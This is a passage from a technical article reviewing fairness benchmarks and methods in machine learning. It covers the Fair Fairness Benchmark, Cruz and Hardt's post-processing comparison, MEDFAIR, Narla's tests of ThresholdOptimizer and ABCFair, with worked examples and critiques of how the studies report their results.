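In the example this is 0.54 + 1 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.46. It would be zero only if the scores had the same distribution in both groups, and then any cut-off would approve the same share of each. Prejudice Remover, another method in this family, penalises mutual information, which measures how much the prediction for a person reveals about their group.

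Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second model, the adversary, which learns to guess each person's group from the first model's output. The first model then learns to predict the outcome while making the adversary fail:

```
objective = prediction error − λ × adversary's error
```

If a good adversary can't predict the group better than chance, the output contains little information about it. But an adversary may also fail because it hasn't learned enough yet. Training can be unstable because each model has to adapt to changes in the other. Han and colleagues test two methods of this type. Adversarial debiasing gives the adversary the predictions. LAFTR gives it an intermediate encoding of each record, and also requires that the encoding keep enough information to reconstruct the record.

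### What 45,079 runs showed

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 GPU hours, or about 20 months on a single GPU. They tried between 10 and 15 values of λ for each method and kept the base model's other settings fixed. Each method therefore got a similar amount of tuning, though the range of values may not have suited every method equally well.

The Fair Fairness Benchmark used six measures of predictive performance and nine of fairness. One of the nine, ABCC, is the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which show the share of each group that scores below any given value. Unlike the demographic parity difference, it doesn't depend on a cut-off. In the example with equal averages, ABCC is 0.35.

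HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, doing especially well on tabular data and less well on photographs. For most methods, a larger λ reliably reduced the gap between groups, so users could choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, with scattered results that didn't change dependably with λ. LAFTR also uses adversarial training but had the steadiest fairness scores of any method during training, so instability isn't common to all adversarial training.

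The evidence for HSIC is weaker than a reader might expect from the number of runs. Han and colleagues combined the datasets in one plot by dividing each method's gap by the ordinary model's gap on the same dataset. This ratio is misleading when the ordinary model's gap is tiny. On ACSMobility, the ordinary model's demographic parity difference between men and women was 0.18 percentage points. A method with a difference of 0.36 points would appear to have doubled the unfairness, although both differences are negligible. The plot for tabular data includes this task and others that Han and colleagues advise against using, but omits COMPAS, which they recommend. HSIC may well be the best of these methods, but a plot limited to the recommended datasets would be better evidence.

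The results on photographs need more caution. Each model trained for 150 steps, with batches of 128 for the celebrity photographs. If each step used one batch, a model trained on at most 19,200 of the 202,599 photographs. Accuracy at recognising smiles had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across ten runs, compared with 0.3 for predicting income on Adult. HSIC's weaker performance on photographs may therefore be partly due to unfinished training.

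Fairness scores were less stable than accuracy. On COMPAS, the standard deviation across ten runs was 1.1 percentage points for the ordinary model's accuracy and 3.5 points for its demographic parity difference by race. Some of this variation is unavoidable because each group's rate is calculated from only some of the people in the test set. Han and colleagues describe the toxic comments as an exception, with steadier fairness than accuracy during training. But the final demographic parity difference by gender still varied by 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 for accuracy.

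### Screening datasets by the ordinary model's gap

A method can't show that it reduces a gap if there is hardly any gap to reduce. Han and colleagues therefore used the ten runs of an ordinary model on each dataset to recommend those with a large and stable gap. This is a useful check that few papers make. Here are some of the results, with the demographic parity difference in percentage points:

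| Dataset and attribute | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, sex | 9.10 | 0.31 | 29 | Recommended |
| ACSTravelTime, sex | 8.60 | 0.45 | 19 | Recommended |
| ACSPublicCoverage, sex | 2.09 | 0.64 | 3.3 | Gap too small |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | Gap too small |
| ACSMobility, sex | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.1 | Gap too small |
| KDD Census, sex | 3.61 | 1.60 | 2.3 | Recommended |
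| Jigsaw, race | 4.56 | 2.28 | 2.0 | Recommended |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10.88 | 4.27 | 2.5 | Unstable |
| German Credit, age | 12.20 | 6.02 | 2.0 | Unstable |

On ACSMobility, about 76.5% of people have the same address as a year ago, and the model is 76.8% accurate. It evidently gives almost everyone the same answer, so it can't treat men and women very differently. Its underlying scores for the two groups are also close, with an ABCC of 0.84 points, compared with 8.27 on ACSIncome.

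The other verdicts are harder to justify. Han and colleagues give no threshold for a stable gap, and no single threshold fits their marks. Jigsaw's gap by race is smaller than Bank Marketing's and varies more relative to its size, yet they recommend Jigsaw and call Bank Marketing unstable. They also recommend KDD Census, a larger dataset related to Adult, though its gap is less stable than Bank Marketing's. Researchers would do better to use the means and standard deviations than the marks.

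The screening also depends on the fairness measure. Han and colleagues reject ACSEmployment for comparisons by sex because its demographic parity difference is 0.6 points. But its equalized odds score is 10.8 points with a standard deviation of only 0.2, which makes this one of the most stable gaps of any dataset they tested. The equal opportunity difference is 0.9 points, so nearly all of this gap must come from false positives, with the model wrongly predicting a job much more often for one sex than for the other. This would be a good dataset for testing a method that equalises error rates. Han and colleagues say that the marks are only their recommendation and that the choice of measure should depend on the application.

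Merging groups can hide a gap too. The Fair Fairness Benchmark treated race as two groups and found a difference of only 0.5 points on ACSPublicCoverage. Simson and colleagues kept nine racial groups on the same task and found models with very large gaps, though some of their groups were tiny.

### Inherited errors and new ones

Mistakes in a shared pipeline affect everyone who uses it. The benchmark includes German Credit with sex as a sensitive attribute, although researchers can't recover sex from that file. Han and colleagues mark the dataset as unstable for both sex and age, which should discourage people from using it, but they don't mention the coding error.

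The Fair Fairness Benchmark also describes some datasets inconsistently. Its dataset summary lists gender and race as Bank Marketing's sensitive attributes, but its results use age. Age must be right, because the bank's file has no column for race or gender. The summary gives a ratio of 1 to 37.58 between the groups. If this is the ratio for age, the smaller group has only about 1,070 of the 41,188 customers, which would explain why the gap is so unstable. For COMPAS, the summary lists age, but the results are for gender and race. The description of Jigsaw, the collection of comments, is a copy of the text about celebrity photographs.

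The training settings also conflict. Han and colleagues give the starting learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. They also describe both halving it and dividing it by ten every 50 steps. Only a start of 0.01 with division by ten fits their rule of stopping at 0.00001 after 150 steps. Readers can settle such questions from the public code, which was not possible for most of the older papers that Simson and colleagues checked.

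### How often would another model disagree?

If fairness scores vary this much between runs, some of the gaps that researchers try to remove may be due to chance in a single run. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They split each dataset into training and test parts in ten ways. For each split, they drew 101 training sets by sampling the training records with replacement, trained a model on each, and applied all 101 models to the same test set. They did this with several types of model on Adult, COMPAS, South German Credit, a Taiwanese credit dataset, three of the ACS tasks for California, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas.

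For each person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree. If B0 of the B models predict "no" and B1 predict "yes", it is

```
self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B0 × B1 / (B × (B − 1))
```

With 101 models, a vote of 91 to 10 gives 0.82, and a vote of 51 to 50 gives about 0.5. In the second case, the prediction depends almost entirely on which training records the researcher happened to draw.

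With random forests on COMPAS, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Two models with the same overall accuracy could therefore disagree about many people. The method exaggerates this somewhat because each resampled training set leaves out about 37% of the records, and models trained on all the records would differ less. But a court or bank that uses one model never finds out which of its decisions another equally good model would have reversed. On Adult, the predictions were more consistent overall but more arbitrary for men than for women.

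Cooper and colleagues propose letting the models vote and declining to classify anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. On Adult, this reduced the error rate of random forests from 17% to 8% among the people still classified. The models had been wrong about nearly 40% of those set aside. On COMPAS, where predictions are inconsistent, the procedure would set aside almost half the defendants. The fairness scores after voting cover only the people still classified, so they don't measure how fairly someone else would decide the remaining cases.

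### Are the benchmarks already fair?

Cooper and colleagues claim that most benchmark datasets are close to fair when researchers average over many models, even without a fairness-aware method. The main exceptions they name are Adult and ACSEmployment, both grouped by sex. If they are right, researchers using these datasets have often been trying to remove noise.

The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Cooper and colleagues define the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people with a negative outcome, but their reported rates can't follow that definition. For COMPAS, they report a false positive rate of 0.14, a false negative rate of 0.192 and an overall error of 0.333. Under the usual definitions, the overall error is a weighted average of the two rates and must lie between them. Here it is their sum, apart from rounding, so the reported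 rates must be shares of everyone in the test set. The same is true in their other tables.

This hides differences between groups that have different outcomes. Dividing by ProPublica's recidivism rates, 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants, gives a rough correction:

| COMPAS, average over 100 splits | Non-white | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of all defendants (as reported) | 14.8% | 12.5% | 2.3 points |
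| False positive rate (corrected) | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| False negatives, share of all defendants (as reported) | 18.5% | 20.7% | 2.2 points |
| False negative rate (corrected) | 36% | 53% | 17 points |

The exact values would be a little different because the non-white group also includes Hispanic and other defendants, but the gaps are clearly not two points. Han and colleagues' results agree with the correction. Their ordinary model had an equal opportunity difference by race of 20 points on COMPAS, averaged over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* gives a gap of 1.8 to 3 points for combined predictions on COMPAS. That gap matches the figures in this study, so it almost certainly has the same problem.

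On Adult, the correction reverses the gap between women and men. Cooper and colleagues report false negatives as a share of everyone in each group, 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. Only about 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, compared with about 31% of the men, so the models miss roughly 48% of the women with high incomes and 37% of the men with high incomes.

Some gaps are too stable to be noise even in the reported figures. In the Texas mortgage data, which has 576,978 records, false negatives under logistic regression differed by 4.0 points between Hispanic and other applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.1. That gap is larger than those Cooper and colleagues regard as close to fair, though they don't list it among the exceptions. They do list ACSEmployment by sex, the task that Han and colleagues rejected because its demographic parity difference was so small.

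The findings on individual predictions still hold, because self-consistency doesn't use the outcomes, and so does the warning about relying on one model. Cooper and colleagues list the most extreme of 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS. With the same rough correction, one had a false positive rate about 24 points higher for non-white defendants than for white ones, while another had almost no difference. An author who started from the first would have a large gap to reduce, and retraining alone might account for some of the reduction. Cooper and colleagues hoped to rerun well-known experiments to see how often this had happened, but the code was almost never available.

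### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on how much a score varies and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is SD, the average of n runs has a margin of error of about 2 × SD / √n. A margin of one percentage point therefore requires about 4 × SD² runs. Han and colleagues' standard deviations for the demographic parity difference give these numbers:

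| Dataset and attribute | Standard deviation | Runs for a margin of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.69 | 2 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.48 | 49 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.27 | 73 |
| German Credit, sex | 4.35 | 76 |
| German Credit, age | 6.02 | 145 |

These are rough estimates, since ten runs don't determine a standard deviation very precisely. Comparing two methods takes about twice as many runs of each if they use separate splits. It usually takes fewer if both use the same splits, because an unusual test set then affects both methods similarly. The ten splits that Friedler and colleagues used are plenty for Adult but leave a margin of more than two points on COMPAS.

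Cooper and colleagues checked their design with far more runs. On COMPAS, 100 splits with 1,001 models each gave much the same averages as ten splits with 101. On South German Credit, they trained 1,001,000 models over 1,000 splits, and the error rate for women still had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between splits, compared with 2.3 for men. More splits would give a more precise average but would not reduce this spread, which arises because each test set contains so few women. They conclude that the dataset is too small to generalise from reliably. The formula has the same limitation, because every split reuses the same 1,000 borrowers. Enough runs can show which method does better on those borrowers, but finding out whether it would do better on others requires data on more people.

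## The Cruz and Hardt comparison: equal tuning and equal starting models

The Fair Fairness Benchmark left out post-processing, so it couldn't test the conjecture by Ding and colleagues that nothing beats separate cut-offs applied to well-tuned boosted trees. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested that conjecture with 11,000 models. The seven years in the title began with *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds and a post-processing method for achieving it. Researchers have since published many methods that they present as improvements on this one. Hardt co-wrote both papers, so he was testing his own method against its rivals.

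### Two errors in earlier comparisons

The first error is to compare methods built on base models of different quality. On ACSIncome, Ding and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.7% for boosted trees and 77.1% for logistic regression. If a new method built on boosted trees is compared with post-processed logistic regression, its base model is 2.6 points more accurate before any fairness adjustment.

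The second error is to compare methods that leave different amounts of unfairness. Most pre-processing and in-training methods leave some difference in error rates, whereas researchers usually apply post-processing until none remains. The lender with 1,000 customers had a model with 81% accuracy and an equalized odds difference of 0.20. A lower cut-off for Group 2 removed the difference and reduced accuracy to 80%. Suppose a new in-training method has an accuracy of 80.3% and a remaining difference of 0.10. The lender can also reach a difference of 0.10 with post-processing, by applying the lower cut-off to a random half of Group 2 and the original one to the other half. It then approves 70 of the group's 100 repayers and 45 of its 300 defaulters, and accuracy is 80.5%, slightly higher than the new method's.

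Cruz and Hardt blame this second error largely on software. A simple search finds the cut-offs for exact equality, but popular packages had no efficient way to find them for approximate equality. The pair developed an efficient method and released it as the Python package error-parity.

### Relaxed equalized odds

Relaxed equalized odds allows the groups' error rates to differ by up to a chosen limit, r:

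```
For every pair of groups a and b, and for both y = 0 and y = 1:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=a, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=b, Y=y)  ≤  r
```

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. Setting r = 0 requires exact equality, and r = 1 allows any difference.

Some allowance for differences between groups is necessary in practice. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give the example of a sample with two repayers in one group and three in the other. The first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so they can match only if the model approves all the repayers or none. Even if the rates matched exactly in a sample, they would almost certainly differ in the whole population.

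Post-processing to a chosen r takes four steps:

1. Train a model as usual and use it to score the people in a validation set, which is separate from both the training and the test data.
2. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. Plotted against each other, these rates form the group's ROC curve.
3. Choose a point for each group so that no two groups differ by more than r on either rate and the total cost of errors is as low as possible. Points between two cut-offs are available too, by applying each cut-off to a random share of the group.
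4. Apply the chosen cut-offs to the test set.

The third step is to solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which usually takes software only seconds. When r = 0, every group must end up at the same point, so a group that the model predicts well has to be moved to a worse point that the other groups can also reach, usually by making some of that group's decisions at random. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, an allowance of 0.05 was enough to avoid random decisions.

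### Unprocessing

Unprocessing is the same procedure with no limit on r. It takes a model trained to be fair and finds the cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, however large the differences between groups become. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

Ordinary models hardly change when researchers unprocess them. If a model is calibrated within every group, the best cut-off is the same for everyone:

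```
best cut-off = cost of a wrong approval
               / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)
```

Equal costs give 0.5, and the five-to-one costs of German Credit give 0.83.

In this example, Model A is the lender's ordinary model and Model B is an invented model trained with a fairness penalty. In Group 1, B approves 228 of the 300 repayers and 66 of the 300 defaulters. In Group 2, it approves 66 of the 100 repayers and 48 of the 300 defaulters. Unprocessing B raises the cut-off for Group 2, so B then approves only 52 of that group's repayers and 24 of its defaulters.

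| Model | Equalized odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 0.20 | 81.0% |
| B, as trained | 0.10 | 78.0% |
| B, unprocessed | 0.24 | 79.0% |
| A, post-processed to r = 0.10 | 0.10 | 80.5% |

As trained, A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is better on both measures. The last two rows make them comparable. With no limit on the difference, A is two points more accurate, so its scores are better. With a difference of 0.10, A is 2.5 points more accurate. The lender would do better to train A and adjust its cut-offs than to train B.

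### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt started with four ordinary algorithms: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with two pre-processing methods, learning fair representations (LFR) and a correlation remover, which strips out the correlation between the inputs and the sensitive attribute. They also used three in-training methods: exponentiated gradient, a related method called grid search, and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted trees. Only 16 combinations were possible, and the four ordinary algorithms on their own brought the total to 20.

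Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 with 50 randomly chosen settings, giving 1,000 models per task. The 11 tasks came from six datasets. Ten were the five ACS tasks, each run once with the four largest racial groups and once with only white and Black people. The eleventh used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), an American survey of health care, to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because other researchers had found faults in them.

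For the ACS tasks, 60% of the records went into training, 20% into validation and 20% into testing. For MEPS, the test data came from a later panel of the survey. On each task, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate one. They then post-processed that model to many values of r, in steps of 0.01, and compared its results on the test data with those of all 1,000 models as originally trained.

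On every task, the single model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness. "Matched" means that any advantage another model had was within the 95% confidence interval. If anything, the comparison helped the other models, because Cruz and Hardt chose the single model and its cut-offs before looking at the test data, but compared it with every other model's test result, including any that were good by luck. On the ACS tasks, each test set had more than 100,000 people, so luck can't have mattered much. On MEPS the intervals were wide, so a match there is weak evidence.

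Fairness-aware training can still help, because some methods produced slightly better scores for post-processing to use. With four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from ordinary boosted trees on two of the five ACS tasks, and from boosted trees combined with the correlation remover or grid search on the other three. (The figures are inconsistent about which of these two methods was best on ACSEmployment.) Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation is one reason for the better scores. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, so trying 50 settings of each algorithm did not equalize computation.

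LFR had done poorly in the folktables experiments, possibly for lack of tuning. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings of it with each base model, and it still achieved fairness only with a large loss of accuracy.

The measured unfairness depended heavily on which groups were included. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had an equalized odds difference of 0.38 with four racial groups, but only 0.16 with two. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the equalized odds difference with two groups was below 0.01 before any attempt to reduce it, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two-group versions to compare methods. They did not test the smallest racial groups, for which separate cut-offs would be hardest to set because each would depend on very few people's records.

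### Why separate cut-offs can be enough

A theorem by Hardt and colleagues explains why post-processing can do so well. Let R be an applicant's true chance of repaying, given everything in their record, including their group. Among all the rules that satisfy equalized odds, there is a best one that uses only R and the group.

Two applicants from the same group may have the same R but different jobs. R already accounts for their jobs, so knowing the jobs doesn't help predict who will repay. A rule that approves one and refuses the other could instead approve each with a probability of one half. Doing this for all such pairs would leave its accuracy and both groups' error rates unchanged on average. A rule based only on R and the group can therefore achieve anything that a complicated fairness-aware method can achieve with the full record.

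Nobody knows R exactly, but Hardt and colleagues also prove that a close estimate is nearly as good:

```
expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d
```

Here d measures how far the model's scores are from R. For each cut-off and each combination of group and outcome, take the difference between the shares of people above the cut-off under the two sets of scores; d is the largest such difference. With d = 0.01, the formula allows a loss of up to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. This is more than the gap between A and B in the example, so the theorem alone couldn't show whether post-processing beats other methods on real data.

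The theorem covers any fairness measure that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions, including demographic parity, although Cruz and Hardt tested only error rates. The best rule varies with the measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that one fixed cut-off per group is enough to equalise approval rates or true positive rates, but that equalising both error rates can require some randomness. For measures based on predictive values, the best rule may accept people below a cut-off instead of above it. The theorem doesn't cover measures that compare individuals, such as a requirement to treat similar people alike.

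### When post-processing fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants will repay. Group 1 contains 450 of the repayers and 50 of the defaulters, and Group 2 contains everyone else. Each person has a good or bad account record, which matches the outcome for 80% of each group.

The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in Group 1, refuses everyone in Group 2 and ignores the account records. It classifies 900 people correctly. A post-processing method that uses only the group and this decision can't distinguish repayers from defaulters within a group, so it can equalise the error rates only by approving the same share of each group at random. It then classifies 500 people correctly on average. But a rule that approved everyone with a good record would classify 800 people correctly and have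 the same error rates in both groups.

The problem disappears if the model gives probabilities. In Group 1, people with good records have a 0.97 chance of repaying and people with bad records have a 0.69 chance. In Group 2, the chances are 0.31 and 0.03. A cut-off of 0.8 for Group 1 and 0.2 for Group 2 approves exactly the people with good records. Anyone using post-processing should therefore apply it to scores, not final decisions. Even scores can fail if the model is too restricted. A model limited to one column would use the group column and lose the information in the account record.

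Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness generally has to be part of training. They propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then correcting the result on the other half. Cruz and Hardt found no real case in which fairness had to be part of training. They think boosted trees give scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data, where such models do well. They didn't test images or text, and they note that scores may be further from the true probabilities on small datasets like MEPS.

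### Knowing the group when making a decision

Using an applicant's group to choose the cut-off may be illegal. American law distinguishes treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race (disparate treatment) from applying an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages one group (disparate impact). Separate cut-offs can reduce disparate impact, but two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because of their race. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses a single cut-off for this reason, and describes separate ones as unlawful in many tightly regulated fields.

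Other writers find the law less clear. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) treats the legality of using race to counteract an algorithm's disparate impact as an open question that courts would soon have to face. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that being aware of race is not in itself discrimination, and that a decision-maker who removes an unfair obstacle from a process has not favored one group over another. This argument is stronger for a lender who corrects its training data than for one who looks up each applicant's race before choosing a cut-off.

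Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, discuss the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that separate cut-offs are disparate treatment, but separate "tracks", in which an algorithm assesses each race differently when calculating scores, are not. If courts accepted this, a model with race as an input could be legal where post-processing was not. Meanwhile, Banks, Charles and Overton (2026) report that the Trump administration has expressed hostility to the disparate impact approach, which gives companies less legal reason to reduce such differences at all.

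Some newer post-processing methods do not need group labels. *CAFP* (2026) runs each applicant through the model once with each value of the sensitive attribute and averages the two scores. This removes the direct effect of the attribute, but if the model has learned to infer race from a postcode, changing the race column does not change that part of the score.

A lender that can't use applicants' group membership has to choose among the remaining methods. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs before any post-processing. The lender would still have to check that the trained model doesn't take group membership as an input.

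### What to report about a hyperparameter search

Equal tuning matters as much as equal base models, and readers can judge it only if researchers report the search space (the values allowed for each setting), the budget, the rule for choosing the winner, the data they applied it to, and the results of every run. The NeurIPS checklist has no question about equal budgets.

A larger budget makes a method look fairer even if the settings have no effect at all. Suppose a method's true gap in true positive rates is 0.10 at every setting, and the test data measure it with a standard error of 0.02. That is roughly the precision available with 800 repayers in each group. Some settings will look better than others by chance, and the researcher reports the best:

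| Settings tried | Average error in the best result | Average gap reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.055 | 0.045 |

An inventor who tries 50 settings of a new method and five of an old one would, on average, report gaps of 0.055 and 0.077 even if the two methods were equally fair. On fresh test data, both gaps would average 0.10. The table's figures apply when the errors at different settings are independent. If the inventor tests every setting on the same people, the errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller, by half if their correlation is 0.75.

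With equal tuning budgets but no fresh test data, the two methods would look alike, but both would look fairer than they are. Testing on fresh data corrects this overestimate. Equal budgets are still needed because some settings are usually better than others, and a researcher who tries more of them has a better chance of finding a good one.

The selection rule can also affect which method ranks first, since the most accurate setting and the fairest one are rarely the same. Cruz and Hardt released the search space for each algorithm and the results for every trained model, with confidence limits. Readers can therefore apply their own rule, and check whether the comparison favoured Hardt's own method, without retraining any models.

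### Selection rules on medical images

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) looked up the model-selection rules in 17 earlier papers on fairness-aware methods and benchmarks. Eight papers chose settings by their results on validation data, each with its own criterion, and three reported the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Five, including the comparison by Friedler and colleagues, stated no rule, although the rule may have been in the code. One reported the best test result separately for each measure, which can combine the accuracy of one model with the fairness of another.

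MEDFAIR is a benchmark of ten medical imaging datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on it and measured the AUC for each group of patients. They compared three selection rules, which can all choose different settings of the same method, as in this invented example:

| Setting | AUC, Group 1 | AUC, Group 2 | Chosen by |
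|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.92 | 0.78 | Best overall AUC, if most patients are in Group 1 |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.82 | Smallest distance from the ideal |
| R | 0.86 | 0.83 | Best AUC for the worst-off group |

The "ideal" combines each group's highest AUC across all settings, here 0.92 and 0.83. Under the last rule, researchers consider only settings on the Pareto frontier, which is defined here by the two groups' AUCs instead of by accuracy and fairness.

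Zong and colleagues first applied the three rules to ordinary training, without a fairness-aware method. Choosing by the worst-off group gave that group a significantly better AUC than choosing by overall AUC, without a significant loss overall. A researcher who used the better rule only for a new method could therefore credit the method with an improvement that came from the rule. Their table gives a brain-scan dataset and an eye-photograph dataset the same overall AUC and the same worst-group AUC, so one row is probably a copying error. This is unlikely to change the result, which covers 18 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute.

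They then compared ordinary training with ten other methods, all under the worst-off-group rule. None was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. This was also true when they trained models on images from one source and tested them on images from another. SWAD, which averages a model's parameters over many training steps and doesn't use the sensitive attribute, ranked highest for the worst-off group.

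This is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds, because with 11 methods and about 18 combinations, a difference is statistically significant only if the average ranks are at least about 3.6 places apart. SWAD's advantage was sometimes large. For age groups in a dataset of skin photographs, the worst-off group had an AUC of 0.87 with SWAD and 0.78 with ordinary training. So the results don't rule out a useful improvement from SWAD.

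Each method got 20 settings for every dataset and attribute, but this covered some methods' options more thoroughly than others'. Ordinary training has one hyperparameter in this search, so 20 settings cover it well. One of the other methods has five, and trying even two values for each would require 32 combinations. Some of the more complicated methods might have done better with a larger search.

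MEDFAIR did not test post-processing, so it can't show whether Cruz and Hardt's conclusion extends to images. It does raise a doubt about equalising error rates in medicine. If a model diagnoses one group better than another, a method can close the gap by making the first group's diagnoses worse, which helps no patient. Zong and colleagues recommend judging diagnostic models by their performance on the worst-off group, and comparing gaps mainly where patients compete for scarce resources, such as intensive care beds.

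### One post-processing tool on eight evaluations

Post-processing can also go wrong when users keep a tool's usual settings. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the post-processing tool in the Fairlearn package, on eight evaluations that included COMPAS, ACS data, MEPS, law school admissions and business loans. Two of the eight used the same law school data, leaving seven independent sources. For each evaluation, Narla trained up to three ordinary models with default settings and measured the demographic parity difference before and after applying the tool.

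| Difference before | Models | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Narla traced all five failures in the first row to avoidable causes. Four were on COMPAS and the ACS data, where a few people determined the result. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool reduced the difference for every model on both datasets.

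The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. Narla had chosen the cut-offs on the records used to train the forest, as in Fairlearn's examples. The forest had memorised those records and was 100% accurate on them, so cut-offs that worked there failed on new students. The difference rose from 0.235 to 0.363, but when the cut-offs were chosen on separate data, it fell to 0.007 instead. The same change reversed the one failure in the middle row. Cruz and Hardt had avoided this problem by choosing all their cut-offs on a validation set.

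Narla concludes that users should measure the difference first and be wary of applying the tool where the difference is small. The last row is weak evidence for this because it covers only four models from two datasets, and one of the three that "worsened" went from 0.018 to 0.019.

The before-and-after comparison also changes both the fairness constraint and the way cut-offs are chosen. The ordinary models used the default cut-off, but ThresholdOptimizer chose cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, which made the lending models predict far more defaults. On the business loans, boosted trees had predicted default for about 2% of borrowers, and the tool raised this to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% defaulted. The difference between business types grew from 0.009 to 0.031, but 0.009 is a large gap when the model flags only 2% of borrowers, and the ratio between partnerships and corporations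 moved much closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04.

To separate the two effects, Narla would have needed a baseline that unprocesses the models, choosing the cut-offs that give the best balanced accuracy with no fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that the study lacks this baseline, so the accuracy losses it reports, which reach 16 percentage points on the law school data, may come as much from the change of objective as from the fairness constraint.

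## ABCFair: methods that solve different versions of the problem

Narla's tests changed two things at once. In *ABCFair*, MaryBeth Defrance, Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University argue that comparisons between methods often have a similar flaw, because the methods were designed for different versions of the problem. A method designed to equalise men's and women's average scores may do badly on a benchmark that compares approval rates for Black women with those of other groups, which it was not designed to equalise.

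### Four differences between methods

Methods differ in the stage at which they act, which limits who can use them, and in the fairness measures they support. Prejudice Remover targets only demographic parity, while exponentiated gradient can also target true positive rates.

Methods also differ in how they divide people into groups. Some accept only one attribute with two values. Others take several attributes, either one at a time (the "parallel" format) or in combination (the "intersectional" format). Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. The approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people alike. Checking each attribute separately therefore shows no gap, but checking the combinations shows a gap of 20 percentage points.

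The last difference is whether fairness is measured on scores or on decisions. The model in the earlier gap-penalty example is perfectly fair by average score but very unfair by approval rate. Scores matter more when a loan officer uses them to decide, while approval decisions matter more if the system makes them itself.

### One pipeline for all the combinations

ABCFair's software stores every person's attributes in all three formats. It lets a method change the data, the training or the output, and evaluates each model on both scores and decisions. It compares groups on seven statistics: positive rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, accuracy, F1 score, and the share of refused people who deserved approval. Users pick the combination that fits their problem and look up which method does best.

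Defrance and colleagues tested four pre-processing methods, five in-training methods and one post-processing method on the five ACS tasks and a small dataset about school students. All the methods used the same neural network for a given dataset. To measure unfairness, they compare each group with the overall rate:

```
violation = the largest value, over all groups g, of
            | rate in group g / overall rate − 1 |
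```

The lender in the first section approved 39% of all customers, 50% of Group 1 and 22.5% of Group 2. Group 1's rate is 28% above the overall rate and Group 2's is 42% below it. The violation is the larger of these gaps, 0.42, while the demographic parity difference is 0.275. When a method outputs scores instead of decisions, the formula uses each group's average score.

### Scores and decisions reverse the ranking

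These are the results for demographic parity on ACSPublicCoverage. Each figure is the best performance among the settings that kept the violation below the limit, averaged over five splits. A dash means no setting met the limit.

| Method | AUC: two groups, limit 0.01 | AUC: intersections, limit 0.20 | Accuracy: two groups, limit 0.01 | Accuracy: intersections, limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no limit | 0.812 | 0.812 | 78.8% | 78.8% |
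| Label flipping | 0.812 | – | – | – |
| Learning fair representations | – | 0.630 | – | – |
| Data repairer | – | – | – | – |
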